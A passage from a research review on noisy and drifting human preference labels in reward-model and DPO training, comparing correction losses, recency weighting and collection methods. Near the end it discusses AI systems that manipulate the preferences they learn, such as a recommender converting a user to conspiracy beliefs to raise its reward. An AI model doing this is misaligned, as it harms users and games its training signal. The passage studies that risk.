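Larger models may tolerate more errors, as Wu suggests, but the evidence is mixed. Gemma's margins held up better than DeBERTa's, and the larger model in Wang's study lost less than the smaller one, but in each case the two models also differed in design. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters did worst on HH-RLHF, keeping 78.9% of its peak accuracy, while a version of the same model already trained for chat kept 92.7%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built reward models from language models of up to 72 billion parameters and trained them on noisy labels.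 The largest made the smallest errors, but without a comparison on clean labels we can't tell whether they resisted the noise better or were better models overall.

### Robust or fragile?

Shen and colleagues' description of preference datasets as "extremely noise invariant" is largely compatible with Gao and colleagues' description of training as "highly sensitive" to noise. Shen's group was describing accuracy at flip rates of up to 30% or 40%, while Gao's group found steep losses in the win rate above 40%. Both saw only gradual losses at lower rates. The signal that halved in Wu's work is the reward margin, which starts to shrink with the first few flips and can halve before accuracy changes much.

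Developers can judge how well a reward model ranks pairs by comparing its accuracy with chance. The margin is a better guide to the model's confidence and the strength of the training signal. Neither replaces a test of the finished system's responses, because selection and training favour responses with extreme scores, and a reward model that ranks ordinary pairs well may rank those responses badly.

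### Errors on close calls

People reverse close calls most often, so errors in real preference data are probably not spread evenly. Wu tested uneven errors by reversing 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest reward margins ("easy" flips) or on those with the smallest ("hard" flips). Hard flips nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while easy flips left it largely intact.

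Wu argues that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. During Bradley-Terry training, once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has almost no further effect on the scores, while close pairs keep changing them. The model may therefore learn finer distinctions from close pairs, and flipping all their labels leaves no correct examples of those distinctions.

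This can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that pairs affect training most when their label contradicts the model by a wide margin, as happens when an easy pair's label is reversed. The averaging method also predicts the opposite of Wu's result. The table assumes normally distributed feature differences and original labels that always follow the true score.

| Labels reversed (30% in each case) | Size of the weights compared with no flips, averaging method | Test pairs on which Wu's DeBERTa model changed its choice |
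|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 40% | 20% |
| Closest pairs | 86% | 40% |
| Clearest pairs | −17% (direction reversed) | 23% |

Reversing the closest pairs does little harm in this calculation because the two options in each pair hardly differ. A neural network is more flexible than a weighted sum, but if it learned all the reversals perfectly, it would be wrong on about 30% of similar test pairs in either targeted condition. The large difference in Wu's results therefore remains partly unexplained. Someone should repeat the experiment with an independent measure of which pairs are close.

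Gao and colleagues found that, at the same overall error rate, errors that fell most often on close calls lowered the win rate about as much as random flips did. They simulated such errors in two ways, one with logistic choice probabilities and one with normally distributed errors in the scores.

The two experiments differ in how often they reversed the labels on close pairs. Response noise makes a person wrong at most half the time on any one pair, so over many similar pairs the wrong answers can at most cancel out the right ones. Wu's hard flips reversed every close pair, so they resemble a consistent bias, such as always choosing the longer of two similar responses, more than hesitation.

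Response noise is also the kind of error a Bradley-Terry model assumes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers generated 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% differed from the noise-free answer. The results still followed the paper's predicted scaling trend, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

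These results, together with the evidence that people waver on close calls, suggest that ordinary wavering is less harmful than Wu's hard flips. The retests of human annotators do not show how often people make the same wrong choice on a whole class of close calls.

### Errors already in the labels

Even at a flip rate of 0%, some labels may already be wrong, unless a model or formula defines the truth in the experiment. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. If all the disagreement came from independent random errors, the test-retest formula would give a higher error rate, about 25% each for researchers and annotators. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites concerns that more than 25% of the dataset is noise.

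Pan and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to flag labels that were probably wrong. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, but only 6% in UltraFeedback, where a language model gave the ratings. Such programs compare each label with a trained model's prediction, so they can flag a sincere but unusual preference as an error. People may also disagree because they have different tastes, so none of these figures directly measures mistakes.

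When a dataset already contains wrong labels, flipping labels at random adds fewer errors than the number of labels flipped, because some flips correct existing errors. If 25% of labels are wrong, flipping a random 10% of the whole dataset raises the error rate to 30%, not 35%, and flipping 30% raises it to 40%.

Wrong test labels also make the damage look smaller. By the earlier formula for measured accuracy, if 25% of the test labels are randomly wrong, any difference in true accuracy appears half as large. DeBERTa's measured losses of 0.9 and 4.5 points would then correspond to true losses of 1.8 and 9 points.

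Using a trained model as the reference avoids the noisy test labels but introduces that model's preferences. A reward model could score well by making the same mistakes as the reference model. The GPT-5 reference was independent of the flipped labels, but Wang and colleagues still measured agreement with a language model rather than with the people whose preferences the system is supposed to learn.

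### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips simulate drift poorly. If an annotator gradually comes to prefer shorter answers, the later labels will favor short answers more consistently than the earlier ones, and a reward model can learn that preference. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not cancel out the bias.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on response length, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. The model's accuracy was 63.3% with the original labels, 62.3% with 10% random flips and 51.7% with 10% length-dependent flips. At higher flip rates, accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower with length-dependent flips than with random ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with 20% length-dependent flips than with 10%, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but random flips did less harm at every rate. *When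 Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports that accuracy falls sharply when the probability of a flip depends on the comparison.

These experiments cover systematic error, but not an annotator who adopts a new rule. A researcher who flips a label assumes that it had a correct value which could be restored. If an annotator changes rules halfway through a dataset, the earlier labels may have been right at the time. Whether they now count as errors depends on which rule the reward model is supposed to learn.

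## Trials of training methods for noisy or changing preferences

Any training method that allows for unstable labels has to assume something about why they are unstable. Some methods assume that labels flip at random, others that errors are more common in certain comparisons, and others that preferences drift. Developers can also change how they collect the labels.

### Random flips

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions. For a single comparison, DPO and ordinary reward-model training both use

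L(y) = −ln(probability the model gives to the recorded label y).

L(−y) is the loss the model would have if the label were reversed. Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − e)L(y) + eL(−y)

Here e is the assumed flip rate. Smoothing stops the model from becoming very confident because of one label, but it doesn't undo the flips. Suppose annotators would choose one response 90% of the time, and random flips then reverse 20% of the labels. The recorded share falls to 74%, and a model that perfectly fits the smoothed labels predicts 64%. The flips shrink the difference in scores from the correct 2.2 to 1.05, and smoothing shrinks it further to 0.59.

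Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [(1 − e)L(y) − eL(−y)] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the loss on the correct label. If the correct label is y, the data contain y with probability 1 − e and −y with probability e, so the numerator averages

(1 − e)[(1 − e)L(y) − eL(−y)] + e[(1 − e)L(−y) − eL(y)].

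The L(−y) terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − e)² − e²]L(y), or (1 − 2e)L(y). Dividing by 1 − 2e gives L(y).

For any single label, the corrected loss can be far from this average. If the flip rate is 20% and the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the corrected loss is −0.63 when the label is intact and 3.03 when it is flipped. The variance of the corrected loss is e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)² times the squared difference between L(y) and L(−y). The fraction is 0.14 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.44 at 20% and 6 at 40%, and it grows without limit as e approaches one half.

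Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded and gives the same best-fitting model. But it also shrinks the signal, so training needs just as many labels as it does with the division. In their theory, noisy data requires about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as clean data, the same factor as in the averaging method. The guarantee also requires bounded scores. Without a bound, a flexible model could keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the margin on every pair in its recorded order, including the flipped ones.

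In their main test, GPT-2-large completed film reviews from the opening words, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. The classifier also supplied the correct labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. After training, the average score was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the correction raised it to 0.94. These were favourable conditions, because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed pairs that were nearly tied. By the formula above, the 10,000 noisy labels were worth about 400 clean ones, which may be plenty for learning to sound positive.

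#### Modelling the flip itself

Wang and colleagues have the model predict the recorded label, errors included. If the model gives a label a probability of p before flips, the data should contain that label with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). Their loss is equivalent to the negative logarithm of this probability. In terms of the score difference s in favour of the recorded label, it is

−ln [(exp(s) + a) / (exp(s) + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e).

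Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss and called it biased, because its average over random label flips does not equal the loss on the correct label. But with enough data and the right flip rate, the best fit still recovers the clean probabilities, so the bias affects the loss's value but not the fitted model.

The two losses treat surprising labels very differently. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of only 2%, and the assumed flip rate is 20%. Under Wang's loss, that label has about a twentieth of its usual effect on the scores, because it is probably an error. The corrected loss instead increases the label's effect and relies on unflipped labels elsewhere to outweigh it.

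Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-5 judged the trained model's responses against those of the model before preference training. The table shows the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Corrected loss | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
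| Wang's loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Smoothing made almost no difference, while either correction recovered most of the lost performance. Wang's loss function had a clearer advantage with separate reward models. Averaged over two tasks and three flip rates, it raised win rates by 4 to 6 points, compared with 2 points or less for smoothing or the corrected loss function.

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, so Wang and colleagues recommend setting it high. They prove that an overestimate does no harm if people's true preferences are always certain, but real preferences can be weak. Suppose an annotator makes no errors and chooses one response 75% of the time. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 30%, Wang's loss can't represent a recorded share above 70%. Training then pushes the two responses' scores as far apart as it can, which turns the kind of weak preference that Ghafouri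 and colleagues considered worth recording into a certainty.

### Errors that depend on the comparison

Pan and colleagues argue that a single flip rate is unrealistic, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison and uses it in place of e in (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). A logistic regression calculates this probability from the responses' length, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the scores the model implicitly gives them. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model. If a label's estimated flip probability exceeds 50%, training pushes the model towards the opposite label.

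The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback with flips that depended on the comparison. The table gives accuracy on test pairs without added flips.

| Loss | Pythia-1B, 20% flips | Pythia-1B, 40% flips | Llama-3.1-8B, 20% flips | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.6% | 51.9% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Label smoothing | 59.0% | 53.9% | 75.2% | 65.7% |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate | 61.7% | 47.7% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
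| Separate flip probabilities | 69.8% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 78.9% |

The last row hardly changes between 20% and 40% flipped labels, probably because the errors were easy to learn. The researchers generated them with a logistic model of the same features, reversing every label where the model's output was at least 0.8. They made the task harder by giving the method only response length as input, but real annotators' errors may not follow such a formula.

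Even a clear pattern in the labels may reflect a real preference rather than an error. If annotators really prefer short answers, their labels will depend on length in much the same way as labels that someone reversed based on length. To tell the two apart, the method uses what the language model learned early in training, on the theory that networks learn general patterns before they memorise mistakes. It could therefore misclassify a genuine but unusual preference as reversed labels.

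*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or a tie, so a close call doesn't have to count as right or wrong. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did better than the other methods at every rate of random label flipping from 5% to 30%.

#### Testing how fragile a preference is

The method in *Learning Where It Matters*, called geometric anchoring, weights comparisons without estimating errors. For each batch of comparisons, it nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin between preferred and rejected responses. It then gives less weight to pairs whose margin falls sharply. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per training step.

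| Flips | Ordinary DPO | Dr.DPO, an earlier robust method | Geometric anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 20%, length-dependent | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, length-dependent | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Geometric anchoring was already 3.5 points more accurate than DPO with no added label flips. Its lead was 2.0 points with 20% of labels flipped at random and 2.8 points with 40%, so much of its advantage may have little to do with resisting added noise. When the flips depended on length, it led DPO by 11.6 points at a flip rate of 10%, but the lead disappeared at 40%. Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. A method that gives less weight to labels the model rates as unlikely can discount correct labels once the model has learned a consistent bias.

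In a separate run with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth. So the weights carried some information about errors, but 70% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were correct.

### Drift

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) give older labels less weight in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the loss on each label by γ^k, where k is the label's age in time steps and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label 20 steps old has 36% of the weight of a new one, and a label 50 steps old has 8%.

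A lower γ removes outdated preferences faster but leaves less data. Son and colleagues split the error into a learning error, from having too few useful labels, and a tracking error, from including labels that reflect old preferences. Weighted labels are as precise as a smaller number of equally weighted ones, which equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With γ = 0.95 and 100 steps of equal size, the weighted labels are as precise as about 39 equally weighted steps. The theoretical choice of γ gets closer to 1 as the total drift shrinks relative to the length of the record.

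Son and colleagues first used a simulated person whose weights turned by 90 degrees over the middle third of 100 steps. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences much better than ordinary DPO. A sliding window, which keeps only recent labels, did about as well but needed more training steps.

They then trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from two reward models, switching from one to the other partway through. If the switch came 20 steps before the end, only 20% of the labels reflected the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learned the old ones. Discounting older labels with γ = 0.95 gives the new ones 65% of the total weight. Discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 points when a late switch reversed nearly all the preferences, but it made little difference when the switch reversed 70% or fewer. Even a 70% reversal is drastic, since replacing all of a person's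 preference weights with random new ones reverses only half of their answers on average.

Non-stationary DPO had a smaller but clear advantage when preferences changed gradually. When the researchers blended American survey opinions step by step into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, it reached more than 60% accuracy on the final opinions, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. Adding the time step to the prompt didn't help much. In another experiment, the labels shifted from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety, and discounting gained more than 10 points. But when that shift was sudden, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would first have to detect.

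People's use of a rating scale can drift even when their preferences stay the same. Someone who scores an agent's behaviour in real time may become stricter as the agent improves, so that a score of 60 late in training reflects better behaviour than a 70 did at the start. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles this by comparing scores only within five-second windows. Each window contains ten scored pieces of behaviour, which give 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as no preference. These comparisons cancel out a uniform shift in strictness, but they don't correct for a change in what the person values.

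### When the remedy doesn't fit

The danger of a mismatch is easy to see when a person answers the same question in 100 rounds, choosing A 80 times and B 20 times. The B answers could be random slips, or the person could have switched to a different decision rule after round 80 and chosen B ever since.

| Cause of the Bs | Noise correction, e = 20% | Recency weighting, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Predicts A, correctly | Usually predicts A, but with the precision of about 39 answers |
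| New rule after round 80 | Predicts A with near certainty | Predicts B, correctly |

Noise correction treats every answer under the new rule as an error, so it does worse than an ordinary fit, which would at least give B a probability of 20%. Recency weighting avoids that mistake, but if the person never changed, it makes random scatter in the estimates about 1.6 times as large. With 10,000 labels, Son and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on data without drift, but the extra scatter could matter much more for someone who has answered only a few hundred questions.

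Combining the two methods would require an estimate of the flip rate that doesn't count changed preferences as flips. A developer could get one by repeating questions within a session. True-and-error models use such repeats for the same reason.

### Changing how labels are collected

#### Repeats or new questions

In the earlier true-and-error example, an 18% reversal rate within a session implied an error rate of 10%. With 200 repeated comparisons, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, and a corrected loss could use it directly. The estimate would miss any error that annotators make both times, such as always choosing the longer response.

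Repeating a question and taking the majority answer can also reduce errors in individual labels. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of seven about 3%. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically with the desired reduction in errors.

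For training, money is usually better spent on getting answers to new questions than on repeating old ones. By the averaging method, a label with flip rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² clean labels. At a flip rate of 20%, three answers to different questions are together worth 1.08 clean labels, while a majority vote of three answers to one question is worth 0.63. In this example, repeating becomes the better use of money once preparing a question costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an answer. Repeating is also more worthwhile for test questions, because errors in their labels distort every comparison between models.

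Someone may also judge a response differently after acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that immediate judgments can mislead when the consequences of an answer come later, as they might with medical or career advice. A second judgment after a few weeks would help, but averaging it with the first would wrongly treat both as measures of the same thing.

#### Ties and strength of preference

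When annotators must choose between two equally good responses, their labels are close to random. Allowing ties, or asking how much better one response is, keeps these labels from being mistaken for firm preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues found that reward models trained on graded labels strongly favoured the wrong response far less often. Such errors matter in reinforcement learning because a large mistaken reward can push the language model far in the wrong direction.

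But a tie does not always mean that the options are equal. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 choices between kidney patients. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could flip a coin instead and did so 30% of the time. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. In the other group, that patient got 89% if the coin flips are left out and 77% if they are split equally between the two patients.

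Neither treatment of the coin flips reproduces the forced choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice, so many people who chose the coin probably leaned one way. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Nearly everyone who had to choose favoured the lighter drinker, but most people flipped a coin when they could. A model trained on the forced choices would give the extra drink far more weight than these people wanted.

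To study why people are indecisive, the researchers fitted several models to 40 choices from each of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. Each model gives patient A, patient B and the coin a score, and the probability of each response is proportional to exp(score). In the simplest version, A's score is its advantage in value over B, B's score is the negative of that, and the coin's score is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, the probability of flipping the coin is 57% if the patients' values differ by 0.2 and 23% if they differ by 2.2. Other versions make the coin more likely when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when neither patient is better on every feature.

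The simplest indecision model fitted best for 27% of people, the version with two deserving patients for 21%, and a standard logit model for only 5%. But on choices held out from fitting, the two indecision models predicted only slightly better, giving the recorded response a typical probability of 0.43 or 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the logit model.

Indecision models also appeared to predict forced choices better than the logit model, but that may be an artefact of the researchers limiting all weights to between −1 and 1. The two models that did best double the difference in value between the patients, so within those limits they could describe more consistent choices than the logit model could.

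Language models are poor substitutes for people in this kind of survey. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), they chose the coin-flip option far less often than human participants, even when the researchers reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney".

#### Filtering annotators

Discarding inconsistent annotators, as developers often do, can waste useful labels. Suppose two annotators give equally many labels, one with a flip rate of 10% and the other with 30%. Under the averaging method, the best weights are proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the annotator's flip rate, so the two annotators get weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Weighting them equally captures 90% as much information as this, and dropping the less reliable one captures 80%. Dropping that annotator would beat equal weighting only if their flip rate were above about 33%.

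Filtering can also change whose preferences the model learns. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features, so keeping only those people would bias a model towards simpler rules. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators gave stricter harm ratings. A filter based on consistency across weeks would remove people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

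Removing individual comparisons can also discard useful information. *PORT* (2026) points out that filtering may remove a whole pair of responses when only part of the text gives a misleading signal. Filters that look for contradictory answers will also remove many close comparisons, which may contain the fine distinctions a model still needs to learn.

### Tests on real changes of mind

Researchers tested most methods for noisy labels by reversing labels artificially. Tests on Anthropic's dialogue data without added reversals include real human errors, but nobody knows which labels are wrong. Son and colleagues created all their preference drift by switching reward models, blending national opinions or changing a simulated person's weights. *Pref-GUIDE* deals with live feedback from people, but over seconds rather than days. The indecision models used real choices from a single session.

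Keswani and colleagues followed real people across sessions, but they fitted ordinary choice models and did not try to correct for noise or drift. They note that most current systems don't track how a person's preferences change. Researchers could use their data to test recency weighting directly, by fitting models with and without it to each person's first four sessions and comparing how well they predict the fifth.

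The possible gain from giving recent answers more weight looks modest. A model trained on the fourth session was only about three points more accurate on the fifth than a model trained on the first. If each session counted half as much as the next, the 240 answers from the first four sessions would be equivalent to about 159 equally weighted ones. Recency weighting would improve predictions only if following the drift raised accuracy by more than the smaller effective sample reduced it.

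## Arguments about which of a person's changing answers to learn

A participant in the five-session kidney study might weigh all eight patient features at first, but only life years and dependents by the fifth session. If the eight features count equally at the start and the two count equally at the end, the angle between the early and late weights is 60 degrees. By the geometry in the theory section, the early and late rules then favour different patients in a third of all pairs, and a model can match only one of the rules on those pairs.

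Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow legitimate changes in a person's answers and ignore arbitrary ones. Legitimate changes come from causes such as reflection or new values, and arbitrary ones from causes such as tiredness or a lapse of attention. They expect people to lose trust in a system that misses a legitimate change, because its reasoning will no longer match their own.

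### Why the rule might have become simpler

Checking eight features in 60 pairs takes effort, so the participant may have grown tired and begun to look only at the two that matter most to them. If so, they still care about the other six, and the model should learn from the early answers.

They may instead have learned what matters to them, and decided after a few hundred pairs that the other six features shouldn't determine who gets a kidney. If so, the later answers reflect their considered view, and the model should learn those.

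Inattention is a less obvious explanation. The participant may have been careless at the start, and noisy answers can make someone who always used two features appear to use eight. If so, the model should learn the two-feature rule and treat the early departures from it as errors. Skimming the top of the list in later sessions would not explain the shift to two features, because the study ordered the features randomly, which would have spread the participant's attention over all eight.

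Survey researchers try to separate fatigue from learning by comparing early choices with later ones. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, a Finnish study, compares the first four choices in a survey with the last four. Fatigue should make the later choices less consistent, and learning should make them more so. That test could mislead here, because a tired person who starts using two features instead of eight may also become more consistent, since two are easier to apply.

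Timing may be more informative for telling fatigue from learning. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart, so tiredness should build up during a session and wear off before the next. If a participant starts the fifth session using all eight features and ends it using two, fatigue is a good explanation. If they use two from the first question, learning is more likely, although they could be bored with the whole study. Half a session gives only thirty answers, which is too few to fit eight weights reliably for one person, so researchers would have to look for this pattern in a group.

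Other surveys offer little help. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns and became more averse to losing whole weekends off as they went along. The researchers could not tell whether this came from clearer preferences, fatigue or strategic answering. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef buyers, cites a review that found no fatigue effects in data from five studies. It also cites research in which people learned to draw finer distinctions between features, the opposite of what this participant did.

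### Early, late, averaged or mixed answers

The best argument for learning a participant's earliest answers is that the participant was fresh and considered everything on the screen. But people who have never chosen between kidney patients may need some practice before they know what they think, and a model fitted only to their first answers would not include the views they form later. This is the best argument against using the earliest answers.

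The latest answers reflect the most experience and are closest to what the participant would choose now. Earlier answers are a poor defence of a recommendation the participant now rejects. But recent answers aren't necessarily well considered, and if they changed because the participant was tired, they are the worst ones to learn from.

A developer could compromise by averaging the early and late weights after scaling them to the same length. The averaged rule is 30 degrees from each original rule and disagrees with each on a sixth of pairs. If fatigue and learning are equally likely, a developer who picks the early or the late rule has an even chance of being wrong on none of the pairs or on a third of them. The expected error is a sixth whether the developer averages the rules or picks one, so averaging only removes the risk of being wrong on a third of pairs. A drawback is that the averaged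 rule gives life years and dependents three times the weight of the other features, a view the participant may never have held.

A model could also learn how often the participant gives each answer. A system can then use this distribution to find cases where the answers conflict and return them to the participant instead of deciding them. But a distribution can hide a change of mind. For the person in the earlier example who gave 80 As and then 20 Bs, an 80% preference for A would describe neither the old rule nor the new one. If the system has to act alone, someone must still decide how to turn that 80% into a choice.

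### Answers endorsed on reconsideration

Researchers could also show participants the pairs on which their early and late choices differ, and ask which choice they stand by. Participants could then reject a rule they had used only because they were tired.

*Fallible but improvable*, a study presented in 2026, tested whether people make their judgments more consistent when they get a second chance. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs. They then judged the cases again under one of three conditions. Each person's inconsistency score is the sum of the gaps between their paired answers, and can range from 0 to 25.

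| How people saw the cases again | Average score, first round | Average score, second round | Average reduction per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Equivalent cases together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Together, after a prompt to check their own consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

Showing the cases together reduced inconsistency significantly more than showing them one at a time. The further gain from the prompt was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Practice may explain part of the improvement in the first row, but it can't easily explain why seeing the cases together helped more.

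After reconsideration, 30% of the inconsistent pairs across the three groups stayed just as inconsistent and 7% became more so. Some people recognised an inconsistency but did not resolve it. Two answers can become consistent if either one moves towards the other, so greater consistency does not show that people ended up with the better answer. This was also one short experiment on inconsistencies between similar cases, whereas the kidney participant changed over several days.

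Choices between lotteries provide similar evidence. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow. One such rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. When people's later choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many revised the choices to fit it, which suggests that they regarded the original choices as mistakes.

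Critics doubt that this procedure is neutral. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that existing methods involve some "education" or "preaching", and that people may break such rules deliberately. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, argues that attributing systematic inconsistencies to individual error is itself a mistake. A participant who sees two conflicting choices side by side may infer that the researcher wants them to match. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe any attempt to elicit preferences as an intervention that helps to form them. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

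People also notice inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found this in two experiments with samples representative of the UK population. A participant might therefore need help to see a conflict in their own answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through a dialogue about their values before a system learns from them. This could help people notice conflicts, but the model's questions could also steer their answers.

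Reconsideration is still the only one of these targets that gives participants a say in which change counts. To limit the pressure, researchers could let people keep both answers and vary whether they show the early or the late choice first.

### A weak preference or no preference

Reconsideration assumes that the participant has a view to endorse. Suppose they choose Patient A 75% of the times they see the same pair, with no pattern in when they do so. A Bradley-Terry model treats this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reading if the person has a real preference. If not, they would exclude the answers or give them less weight.

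Defenders of the Bradley-Terry approach can reply that a better noise model would solve the problem by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator and each question, so that random answers would have little influence. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that this treats different kinds of problems as if they differed only in the amount of noise. Some answers contain no information about a person's values, while others are informative only if the wording stays the same.

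It takes many repeats to tell a weak preference from none. Four tosses of a coin will give the same result at least three times in 62.5% of cases, while 20 tosses will give the same result at least 15 times in only 4%. Repeats alone are not enough, because a person who always picks the patient on the left will choose A 75% of the time if A appears there in 15 of 20 presentations.

Balancing the positions removes that bias, and the person's answers then split evenly. Even splits add little false information about which patient the person prefers. Some come from people who have thought about the pair and consider the patients equal, and excluding their answers would discard that judgment. The case for exclusion is stronger when a cue such as wording pushes many people who have no view toward the same answer.

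### When the system changes the preference

A system that advises the participant could cause the change it then learns. Suppose it highlights life years and dependents on every screen, and its developers reward it for predicting the participant's later choices. Choices based on only those two features are probably easier to predict, so training could favour highlighting that makes the participant ignore the other six.

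Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a system's actions can change a person's evaluations. In one example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially rates this content at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further recommendation of it at +100.

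The result depends on which version of Bob does the rating:

- If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him breaks even after two recommendations and pays off from the third.
- If only his final preferences count, converting him pays off immediately.
- If only his initial preferences count, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns those preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to change his mind.

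Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, including these three. They find that each can either encourage harmful influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious target allows a plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

The ratings are invented, so the example shows that a target can fail but not how often it would. It also shows why a formula can't identify legitimate change, since the same numbers could describe someone who hates their first piano lesson and later loves playing. Carroll and colleagues accept that someone has to make a moral judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

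Developers can at least measure a system's influence by comparing people's choices with what they would have chosen without it. If people who see no highlighting also come to base their choices on only two features, the highlighting is probably not the cause, though this would not show that the narrower rule is better. Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole course of a person's preferences rather than those at one moment, and want changes to be free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Their proposal still requires a judgment about what counts as manipulation.

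### Whether stated reasons would settle the question

Keswani and colleagues conclude from the five-session study that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. In their earlier interviews about kidney allocation, two people simplified the problem for different reasons. One had a moral reason for ignoring the difference between one dependent and two: "the suffering is enormous in both situations". The other found a pair very difficult and needed a way to decide, saying "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". A model fitted only to their choices could not capture this difference.

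The interviews also show the limits of asking people to explain their choices. Keswani and colleagues report that six of their 20 interviewees were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answer. Most thought they weighed the features, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Interviewees often confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Some changed their minds while explaining themselves, so an interview can alter the preference it is supposed to explain. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check the stated reasons against considerations that people left out.

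People have some insight into how they choose. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compares people's descriptions of how they chose with models fitted to their choices. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants correctly identified every part of their method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

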